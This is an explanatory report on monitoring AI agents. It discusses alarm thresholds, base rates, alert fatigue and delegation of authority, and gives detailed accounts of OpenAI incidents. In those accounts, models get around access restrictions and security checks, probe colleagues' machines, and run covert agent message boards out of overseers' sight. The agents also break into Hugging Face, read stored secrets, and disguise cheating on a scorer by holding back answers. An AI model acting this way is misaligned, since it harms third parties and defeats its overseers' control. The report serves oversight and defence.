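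In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then posted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

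In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check stopped it, it found a way around the check and said so to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because a sequence of acceptable-looking steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, and gave users a better view of long sessions. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI then built a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

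To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every missed one to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The model started another agent session with fewer restrictions than the job required.
- When a resource went missing, the model explored its user's other machines and tried without success to get into some that belonged to other employees.
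- When its commands hung, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out.

The second and third examples might have been more serious if the attempts had succeeded. Rating severity by what the model tried to do would give better warning than rating it by the damage done. The replay test also has limited power, because a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, and OpenAI doesn't report how many actions the monitor caught or missed.

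OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less.

### Whether the fixes reached the cause

In July 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argued that the central problem remained, because the model still puts completing its task above its instructions and the user's obvious intent. Fixing each failure as it appears may leave that tendency in place until a more capable model finds something the monitor misses. He doubts that the model simply forgot that it should stay within its restrictions. He also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its previous safeguards caught the incidents only afterwards.

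OpenAI's examples partly support him. A model that explains how it is getting around a check hasn't forgotten that the check exists. In the contest, the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that let it finish the task. But the experiments by Shen and colleagues show that forgetting is a real problem too, and OpenAI says that memory training helped, so both causes are probably at work.

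OpenAI says that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it doesn't report how often the model *tried* to exceed its limits before and after the new training. Those rates would make the dispute easier to settle, because they would help show how much of the improvement comes from the model behaving better and how much from a monitor stopping it.

OpenAI argues for limited, monitored use because test conditions never fully match real ones and no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A small deployment reveals failures while the company can still pause the model. The argument is strong when failures are visible and reversible, but OpenAI couldn't undo the public posting. Mowshowitz agrees that learning from deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying cause. He thinks the right response to repeated incidents might even be to restart training,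 though he acknowledges that this standard currently looks unreasonably high.

### How people's supervision changes

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

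Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Users who no longer approve each step can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could increase even if people paid less attention. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

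A study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence that approving each step makes people complacent. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The study supports a product that Anthropic was making the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

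In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in Resilient Cyber's security newsletter, also calls the picture more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything". Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. In the payroll example, a manager would be more likely to notice the problem in a plan to copy payroll data into a shared folder than in four separate requests.

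Moving from approving each action to supervising the agent is sensible if an automated check covers individual actions and a person still reviews the plan and can step in. It becomes trust drift when the only reason is that nothing has gone wrong so far. After 100 runs without harm, the true rate of harmful runs could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Those runs are also evidence only about similar tasks, so 100 runs spent safely writing reports are weak evidence of how an agent will handle deletions.

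Standing permissions are another source of trust drift, because they outlast the task they were granted for. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow practically any command. Anthropic's automated mode suspends the broadest rules while it is active.

### How authority passes between agents

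A coordinating agent often divides a job among helper agents and sends them instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this can make an unauthorised task look authorised. The coordinator's message appears in the helper's context where the user's message would normally be, so the helper treats any instruction in it as the user's request.

Suppose the agent in the storage clean-up had told a helper to delete the other team's "exports" folder. The helper would have followed a clear instruction, and a monitor that checked only the helper's run would have detected nothing wrong.

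Anthropic therefore checks the handover twice. When the coordinator delegates a task, an automated classifier compares the task with what the user asked for and can block it. A web page or file may mislead the helper while it works, so the classifier also reviews the helper's actions when it finishes and attaches a warning to the result if something looks suspicious.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agents' tool calls, but not the agents' explanations, because these might persuade it to approve something harmful. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse when it also received the agents' messages and the tool results. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

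In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but allowed the action based on consent that didn't cover it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Approving an action once also doesn't give the agent permission to take similar actions later.

The log of access can help prevent authority from growing as it passes between agents. A helper should receive only access that the coordinator has and that the helper's part of the job needs:

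G_helper = G_coordinator ∩ N_subtask

Here ∩ means the access that appears in both sets. If the coordinator may read and delete files in one project and the helper only has to list them, the helper gets read permission but not delete permission. The coordinator can't pass on access to another team's storage because it doesn't have that access itself.

The harness should also attach the user's original request to every delegated task so that a monitor can compare the two. Agents may misreport who asked for what. For example, the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" could have sent instructions under a colleague's name. These measures don't cover messages sent outside the harness, such as those on the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

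## Choosing the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its score rises above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed warnings but produces more false alarms.

Suppose the scores of healthy runs follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of failing runs have the same spread but a higher average, which is 1 for a weak monitor and 2 for a better one.

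| Threshold | False alarms | Recall, weak monitor | Recall, better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 7% | 31% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.5 eliminates nearly all of the weak monitor's false alarms, but also most of its correct alarms. The better monitor has higher recall at every threshold because its scores contain more information about failure. An operator could get that information by combining four independent measurements, each as good as the weak monitor, or by adding a new source, such as a card statement that reveals a wrong hotel bill.

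After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found attacks that got past the automated check in Claude Code, Anthropic gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It doesn't give the false-alarm rates before and after, so some of the gain could come from making the check stricter. In an earlier test, a version that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

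### False alarms add up over a long run

If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

If each normal step independently has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% for a run of 100 steps, but over 99% for a run of 5,000. To keep it at 5% over 1,000 steps, the operator would have to reduce the chance at each step to about 0.005%, which lowers recall. With normally distributed scores, a single bad step that typically scores 3.5 standard deviations above average would set off the alarm 66% of the time at the 0.1% threshold and 35% of the time at the 0.005% threshold.

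Steps in a real run aren't independent. A slow network might cause ten false alarms in a row and then none for hours. If false alarms averaged one per 1,000 steps but always came in bursts of ten, only about 10% of 1,000-step runs would contain any. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on whole runs of realistic length, as Dubey does by setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run.

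Another option is to make each false alarm less disruptive. Claude Code's check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, which gives an 87% chance of at least one wrong block in 500 checked actions, if they are independent. Anthropic designed the check so that the session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness prompts the user, or stops the session if no user is available.

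At a rate of 0.4%, wrong blocks alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 checked actions on average. Many actions, such as reading files, skip the check, so few sessions today would reach 5,000 checked actions. But a fixed limit of 20 will interrupt any healthy agent that runs for long enough.

### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

The precision of a monitor depends on how common failures are. If b is the share of runs that are heading for harm, known as the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

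precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, of which 100 are on course to cause harm. Its monitor has a recall of 54.8% and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The monitor catches about 55 of the harmful runs, but it also flags 5.2% of the 99,900 others, or about 5,195. About 1 in 96 of the roughly 5,250 alarms is therefore correct.

The company could add a second check with the same rates. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the results depend on whether the company requires both to flag a run or only one:

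| Rule for an alarm | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the run | 55 | 5,195 | 1 in 96 |
| Both checks flag the run | 30 | 270 | 1 in 10 |
| Either check flags the run | 80 | 10,120 | 1 in 128 |

Requiring both checks raises precision to about 10%, but 70 of the 100 harmful runs now get through.

The base rate in this example is invented, and the other two rates are borrowed for illustration from Dubey's test of a judge model on planted faults. The problem is well known in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to two real intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that flags all 20 must flag no more than about 1 in 100,000 of the other records. With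 a seemingly low false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector far more than its recall does. The same is true of the 100,000 runs, where 1 alarm in 53 would be real with perfect recall, compared with 1 in 10 with the original recall and a tenth as many false alarms.

### Two-stage monitoring

Operators often run a check that needs little computing on everything, then a more intensive check on whatever the first one flags, mainly to save computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this design to cut the extra computing needed for its filters on model outputs from 23% to about 1%.

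Dubey simulated a system for agents in which a telemetry monitor calls a judge model only when a run looks suspicious. Dubey first assumed that the judge would catch 90% of faults and raise false alarms 2% of the time. Under those assumptions, the system kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would have produced, with only 8% of the judge calls.

Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts:

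| | Assumed | Measured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 54.8% | 44–65% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5.2% | 2.0–13% |

With the measured rates, the system kept 43% of detections instead of 82%, while saving as many calls as before. The simulation used artificial telemetry, so a live system might keep a different share, but the drop is a good reason to measure a judge before designing around it. The measured rates are also imprecise, and within their confidence intervals the share of real alarms in the 100,000 runs could be from 1 in 32 to 1 in 296.

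Real checks are rarely independent, and their dependence can help or hurt. If both react to the same harmless oddity, the second will confirm many of the first's false alarms. Suppose it confirms half of them, along with 90% of the real alarms. The company would catch 49 harmful runs, but only 1 alarm in 54 would be real.

Checks that miss different faults cause the opposite problem. In one of Dubey's datasets, the monitor caught every run in which a fault had corrupted the data the agent read, while the judge caught 18% of them. Requiring the judge to confirm each alarm would therefore discard most of the monitor's correct alarms in these runs. Raising an alarm when either check flags a run would work better for these faults, but it would also produce more false alarms.

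Claude Code's check also has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and the second reasons carefully about whatever the first flagged. According to Anthropic, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. It cleared about 95% of the wrong flags and kept about 89% of the correct ones. Both stages read the same text, so a second check can help without being independent if it uses the evidence better. However, the 89% is based on about 50 dangerous actions, and precision could still be low. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1 block in 49 would be justified.

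Adding a person to an automated check may help less than expected. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Stopping a command when either the check or the tester blocked it would therefore have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Testing the two- and three-sigma rule

Setting the threshold at a round number of standard deviations is a common way to avoid estimating all these rates. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three, for metrics such as the number of tool calls or the tokens used per session.

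An operator who checks a metric every hour gets 720 readings in 30 days. The table gives the expected number of false alarms if healthy readings follow a normal distribution and only high readings trigger an alarm.

| | Above 2 standard deviations | Above 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of healthy readings | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| One metric, in 30 days | 16 | 1 |
| Four metrics for each of 50 agents, per day | 109 | 6 or 7 |

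One false critical alert a month is tolerable for a single metric, but at a company with 50 agents, the same rule produces more than a hundred false warnings a day. These false alarm rates double if unusually low readings also trigger alarms.

Costs and token counts probably don't follow a normal distribution, because a few sessions use far more than the rest. If the readings follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, one metric produces 36 false warnings and 13 false critical alerts in 30 days. That is 13 times as many false critical alerts as the normal distribution predicts.

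AWS warns that too short a history causes false alarms, which erode confidence in the whole system. But its minimum of two weeks of data contains only 336 hourly readings. If readings are normally distributed, fewer than one of these would be more than three standard deviations above the mean on average, which is too few to check how often healthy readings cross the critical threshold. AWS also recommends software that adapts to daily and seasonal patterns. This prevents false alarms from predictable peaks, such as busy Monday mornings, but not from random variation.

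A better starting point is the number of false alarms the staff can handle. To limit false critical alerts to about one a month across all 200 metrics, the company would need a threshold of about 4.35 standard deviations if the metrics were normally distributed, and probably a higher one for real costs.

### What frequent alarms do to people

Security teams have had this problem for decades. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of the alerts were connected to successful attacks. From 2020 onwards, a router handled some alerts automatically, so people didn't have to read them all.

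About half of the alerts (49%) were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. An agent monitor will produce them too. For example, a rule against using an administrator's key would correctly flag an agent whose engineer had approved the key by phone. A more accurate rule wouldn't help, because the monitor has no information about the approval.

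The flood of alerts didn't guarantee good coverage either. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who review them. It randomly assigned participants, recruited largely through university computing courses and mailing lists, to review 50 alarms about suspicious logins. The analysis covers 51 people.

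| | Half of the alarms false | 86% of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Median time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The lower base rate of real alarms in the second group could alone explain the fall in precision, so the fall isn't good evidence that false alarms impair judgment. On average, people in the first group escalated 78% of real alarms and about 28% of false ones. At those rates, precision on the second group's alarms would be about 31%, which is lower than that group's actual average of 42%. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms are a burden. Each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms. The experiment also took less than an hour, so it can't show what happens after months of false alarms.

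Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats such a decline as one of three measures of alert fatigue, along with the false-alarm rate and the share of alerts left without a decision. A company could measure the decline among its own reviewers by occasionally planting an alarm with a known answer.

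People also respond to false alarms by changing the rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one for a type of attack.

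Each exclusion may be reasonable when someone adds it. In the storage clean-up, an engineer tired of false alarms might have excluded clean-up jobs from the rule on administrator's keys, and the alarm at 10:20 would never have come. Giving every exclusion an expiry date would force someone to reconsider it.

### A hospital warning system that reduced deaths

Researchers can test warnings more strictly in hospitals, where they can measure whether fewer patients die. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that analyses when and how often nurses check on a patient. Nurses check more often when something seems wrong, so the pattern of their visits may reveal a problem before vital signs do. CONCERN updates each patient's risk score every hour. Clinicians see the risk as green, yellow or red, according to Liu's summary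 for the medical site JournalFeed.

Researchers tested CONCERN in a year-long trial that randomly assigned whole hospital units, instead of individual patients, to use the system or continue as usual. The trial covered 74 units and 60,893 hospital stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*. In the units with CONCERN, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and stays were 11.2% shorter.

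This is much stronger evidence than a high AUROC, because it includes what people did with the warnings. But it covers the score, display and response together, so it doesn't show how much the choice of thresholds mattered.

Other hospital scores have a less convincing record. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for vital signs and recommends calling a rapid response team at seven or more. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) says that NEWS lacks consistent evidence that it improves outcomes and may cause alarm fatigue. Gazmuri and colleagues aren't neutral, since they run a competing system at their own hospital, but *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) also reports that the current version, NEWS2, produces many false alarms.

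Patient deterioration in hospitals also has a higher base rate than most companies would expect for harmful runs. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, 38 of 905 ward patients deteriorated, about 4%. With the recall and false-alarm rate from Dubey's judge, about 1 alarm in 3 would be real on such a ward, compared with 1 in 96 for the company's runs. A single alert in the ward study was not very specific, but patients who needed intensive care received more alerts than the others, so the number of alerts was informative.

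### Reducing the number of alarms to review

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring the riskiest runs most closely, which raises the base rate of harmful runs among those monitored. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful runs are among the 10,000 in which an agent may delete data or spend money. If a company raises alarms only on those 10,000, it catches 44 harmful runs, and 1 alarm in 13 is real. Requiring two independent checks on every run would catch only 30, with slightly better precision. Monitoring by risk, however, depends on knowing which runs are riskiest.

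**Grouping.** A monitor can combine related alarms into one case. In the storage clean-up, six identical retries should produce one alarm, and the alarm for using the administrator's key should join the same case. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules without a limit on repeated alerts caused significantly more work. Grouping loses little information as long as a new kind of alarm can still raise the priority of an existing case. If it can't, the engineer might see only "repeated requests" and miss the use of the key.

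Reviewers can rank alarms and start with the most serious. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a score for ranking security alerts. It combines the severity that each rule's writer assigned with how many alerts affect the same computer or user in a short time, how many different rules they come from, how rare they are and whether they recur at regular intervals. Over eight datasets, the score's average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Most of the data came from test networks with simulated attacks, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

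We can roughly estimate how this could affect the 5,250 alarms in the earlier example, of which 55 are real. The estimate assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the ranking works as well for agents as for networks.

| Order of review | Real alarms among the first 300 |
|---|---|
| Random | 3 |
| Ranking with an AUROC of 0.72 | 12 |
| Ranking with an AUROC of 0.92 | 35 |

A daily digest replaces many interruptions with one report, but an alarm raised at a random time waits 12 hours on average to be reported. The clean-up agent deleted the folder 12 minutes after it used the administrator's key, so a digest would have come too late to prevent this. A digest would suit the agent that opens slightly more customer records each week. A compromise is to wait briefly for a second sign before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such waiting-time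 policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

With a **fixed review budget**, the company decides how many alarms its staff can examine properly, and they work down the ranked list until their time runs out. Uetz and colleagues evaluate their ranking with this practice in mind. Reviewing 300 alarms at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. The budget protects reviewers from overload. It also makes the effect of understaffing visible, since 20 of the 55 real alarms in the example would remain unread even with the better ranking.

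A review budget fails when many agents go wrong at once, for example after a bad update, because the number of real alarms rises but the number of reviews doesn't, so staff should track how many high-ranking alarms they leave unread each day. If an agent is about to do something irreversible, such as delete customer data, the alarm should skip the queue, however many others rank above it.

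## From alarm to decision: the warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. That person has to receive the alarm, understand it, connect it with earlier signs, and have either the authority to stop the work or quick access to someone who does. In the storage clean-up, an engineer who received the alarm at 10:20 would have to realise that the agent shouldn't be using an administrator's key. The six retries at 09:53 would help the engineer see that the agent was lost. The engineer would then need permission to suspend the key.

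The chance that an alarm leads to a stop is the product of the chances at each step, given that the previous steps succeeded:

P(stop) = P(received) × P(understood) × P(linked) × P(stopped)

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, 66% of alarms lead to a stop. If one of them succeeds only 30% of the time, the figure falls to 22%, however good the monitor is. Some signals are serious enough to act on alone, so they don't need the linking step. The total delay across the steps also has to be shorter than the lead time.

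OpenAI's agents showed several warning signs before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the intrusion the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they could all fetch software from a shared package store.

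### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

OpenAI published a technical report on the case on 26 August 2026. It gives these dates and decisions:

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Agents had begun to leave one another notes in the package store | None |
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using this message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | None reported |
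| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the store as a message board and as a way through the network | No need to stop the evaluation |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders | An intruder had administrator-level control of the store | Take the store offline, close the known route and rebuild |
| 7 July | Leaders handling the incident | The repairs were in place; they did not know about the message board or its significance | OpenAI resumed evaluations |
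| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents were breaking into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | Security responders | Unusual account activity came from ExploitGym runs | Begin to stop the runs |
| 20 July | Security responders | The agents held Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced | Block all new runs and inform Hugging Face |

An agent in a training run wrote the first note because it needed a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Because OpenAI had given them a shared login for the store, a permissions check would have found nothing wrong, but a check on what they used the store for could have raised an alarm.

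The team that saw the message board in late May had the earliest known chance to respond, about 46 days before the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded, whom it told or whether it could have stopped the runs, so it is unclear whether the team misunderstood the sign or lacked the authority to act on it.

People received the alarm of 27 June and investigated it. A security tool had noticed an agent scanning the network, and the responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board. Network scanning is weak evidence of trouble in a hacking test, because healthy agents may do it too. Messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated are much stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of evaluations are out of control, and that scanning occurs in 60% of those and 30% of healthy ones. An evaluation with scanning then has a 2% chance of being out of control.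 If message boards appear in 20% of out-of-control evaluations but only 0.1% of healthy ones, an evaluation with a message board has a 67% chance. Investigating an ambiguous sign can therefore be worthwhile, because it can lead to a much clearer one.

The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons, but the staff may have thought hacking behaviour was normal in a hacking test. The alarm still counts as a missed warning, even though the monitor worked.

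On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator's account and other signs of a takeover. They handled the security repair competently and told the store's maker about the flaw. But those in charge did not know what the on-call staff had learned eight days earlier. With that knowledge, they could have asked why so many supposedly separate agents had used the same route, and whether the agents would look for another one.

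The internal research model behind most of the activity had trained while the first message board existed, and the repairs didn't change what it had learned. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. The blocked attempt was a useful sign because it showed that the agent was trying to leave, but a company that counts only successful escapes would have missed it.

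OpenAI received no alarm about the intrusion itself. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) lists OpenAI's failure to notice the intrusion for a week among the main findings and calls its monitoring inadequate.

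The alert that led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. To prevent this, responders would have had to act within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, whereas OpenAI had had weeks to respond in May and June. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July.

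### Signs that OpenAI found afterwards

OpenAI's models had never given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. They were therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as the other tasks.

This would have been a practical early indicator, because OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks before the July runs. It could then have watched those runs more closely, ended them sooner or removed the tasks. Some of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible to solve as intended, since the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked that way. That is more than the 22% of tasks left unsolved, so models may have found the answers to some of the solved tasks in another way.

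Agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model may do on a task. Some were allowed far more than OpenAI's customers can use. OpenAI concludes that agents turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked. But even if an agent's behaviour doesn't change, a longer run has more chances to come across the board or set off a false alarm. The rate of joining per step would help to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report it. In either case, the total risk matters when deciding how closely to watch a run.

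OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that had produced the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents occurred at a roughly constant rate throughout. The serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A monitor that counted incidents would have found nothing to report. This invented example shows why:

| Week | Minor cases | Serious cases | Total | Weighted score |
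|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 119 |
| 4 | 92 | 8 | 100 | 252 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 480 |

The weighted score, which counts a minor case as 1 and a serious case as 20, quadruples while the total number of cases stays at 100. CUSUM wouldn't help if applied to the total, because there would be no deviation to add up. A separate count of serious cases would also work, and it wouldn't require arbitrary weights.

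A live monitor, though, would need someone to decide in advance what counts as serious. OpenAI says that it improved its review method's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident "with the benefit of hindsight", and nobody there was looking at these curves in June. OpenAI also plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they remained rare and that a live monitor would have had few examples.

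During part of the training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, often when the tools they needed were missing or broken. Sometimes they completed the task this way and earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely in future. Simply counting these probes might have given a warning before any agent reached Hugging Face.

### Whether other safeguards would have caught it

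OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, it ran "auto-review", a model that checks an agent's risky actions before they take effect, on a set of runs from the incident. It says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI account published the same day, refers instead to "a multitude" of dangerous actions, which could mean most of them or far fewer.

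The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described its activity as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A judge model that read this sentence should recognise a problem fairly easily.

But the evidence is weak. OpenAI tested its own product on an incident it already understood, and it doesn't report the number of runs, the share of actions flagged or the false-alarm rate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents in the July experiments in the tens of thousands, of which about 1,200 used the message board. If 20,000 agents were running, a 5% false-alarm rate among the 18,800 that didn't use the board would have produced about 940 false alarms.

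OpenAI also reports that its production instructions and harness can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside an ExploitGym task, based on a test it built after the incident. Even if the figure is right, a small risk per agent can matter when thousands of agents run at once and share what they find. About 700 agents took part in the attack. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and one agent was enough to start the main message board. But seven agents would have found it much harder to divide the work as the 700 did, so the benefit could be larger than the figure suggests.

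Some production safeguards had to be off during the July evaluations, because a filter that blocks hacking would make a test of hacking ability pointless. A monitor that watches for agents leaving the test environment would not interfere with the test in this way. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models during training and coding work, but it did not run those monitors on the July evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

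A day's warning would probably be enough to stop an evaluation. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion and led people to the message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI would have to show that its staff would respond differently to a new alert, and replaying old runs cannot show that. Its new rules address the staff response by defining which behaviour must be escalated, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop the work. They also set a 30-minute deadline for the most severe alerts.

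### What the outside investigators found

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their work confirms the scale of the communication and helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that learning how the automatic scorer worked was the more important motive. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden text for any task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same work, says that they developed it within four hours. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version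 of the scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers at once.

A sudden rise in test scores is an obvious sign of cheating, but the agents held back their answers while they prepared the deception. A monitor tracking scores would therefore have raised no alert during the most dangerous period.

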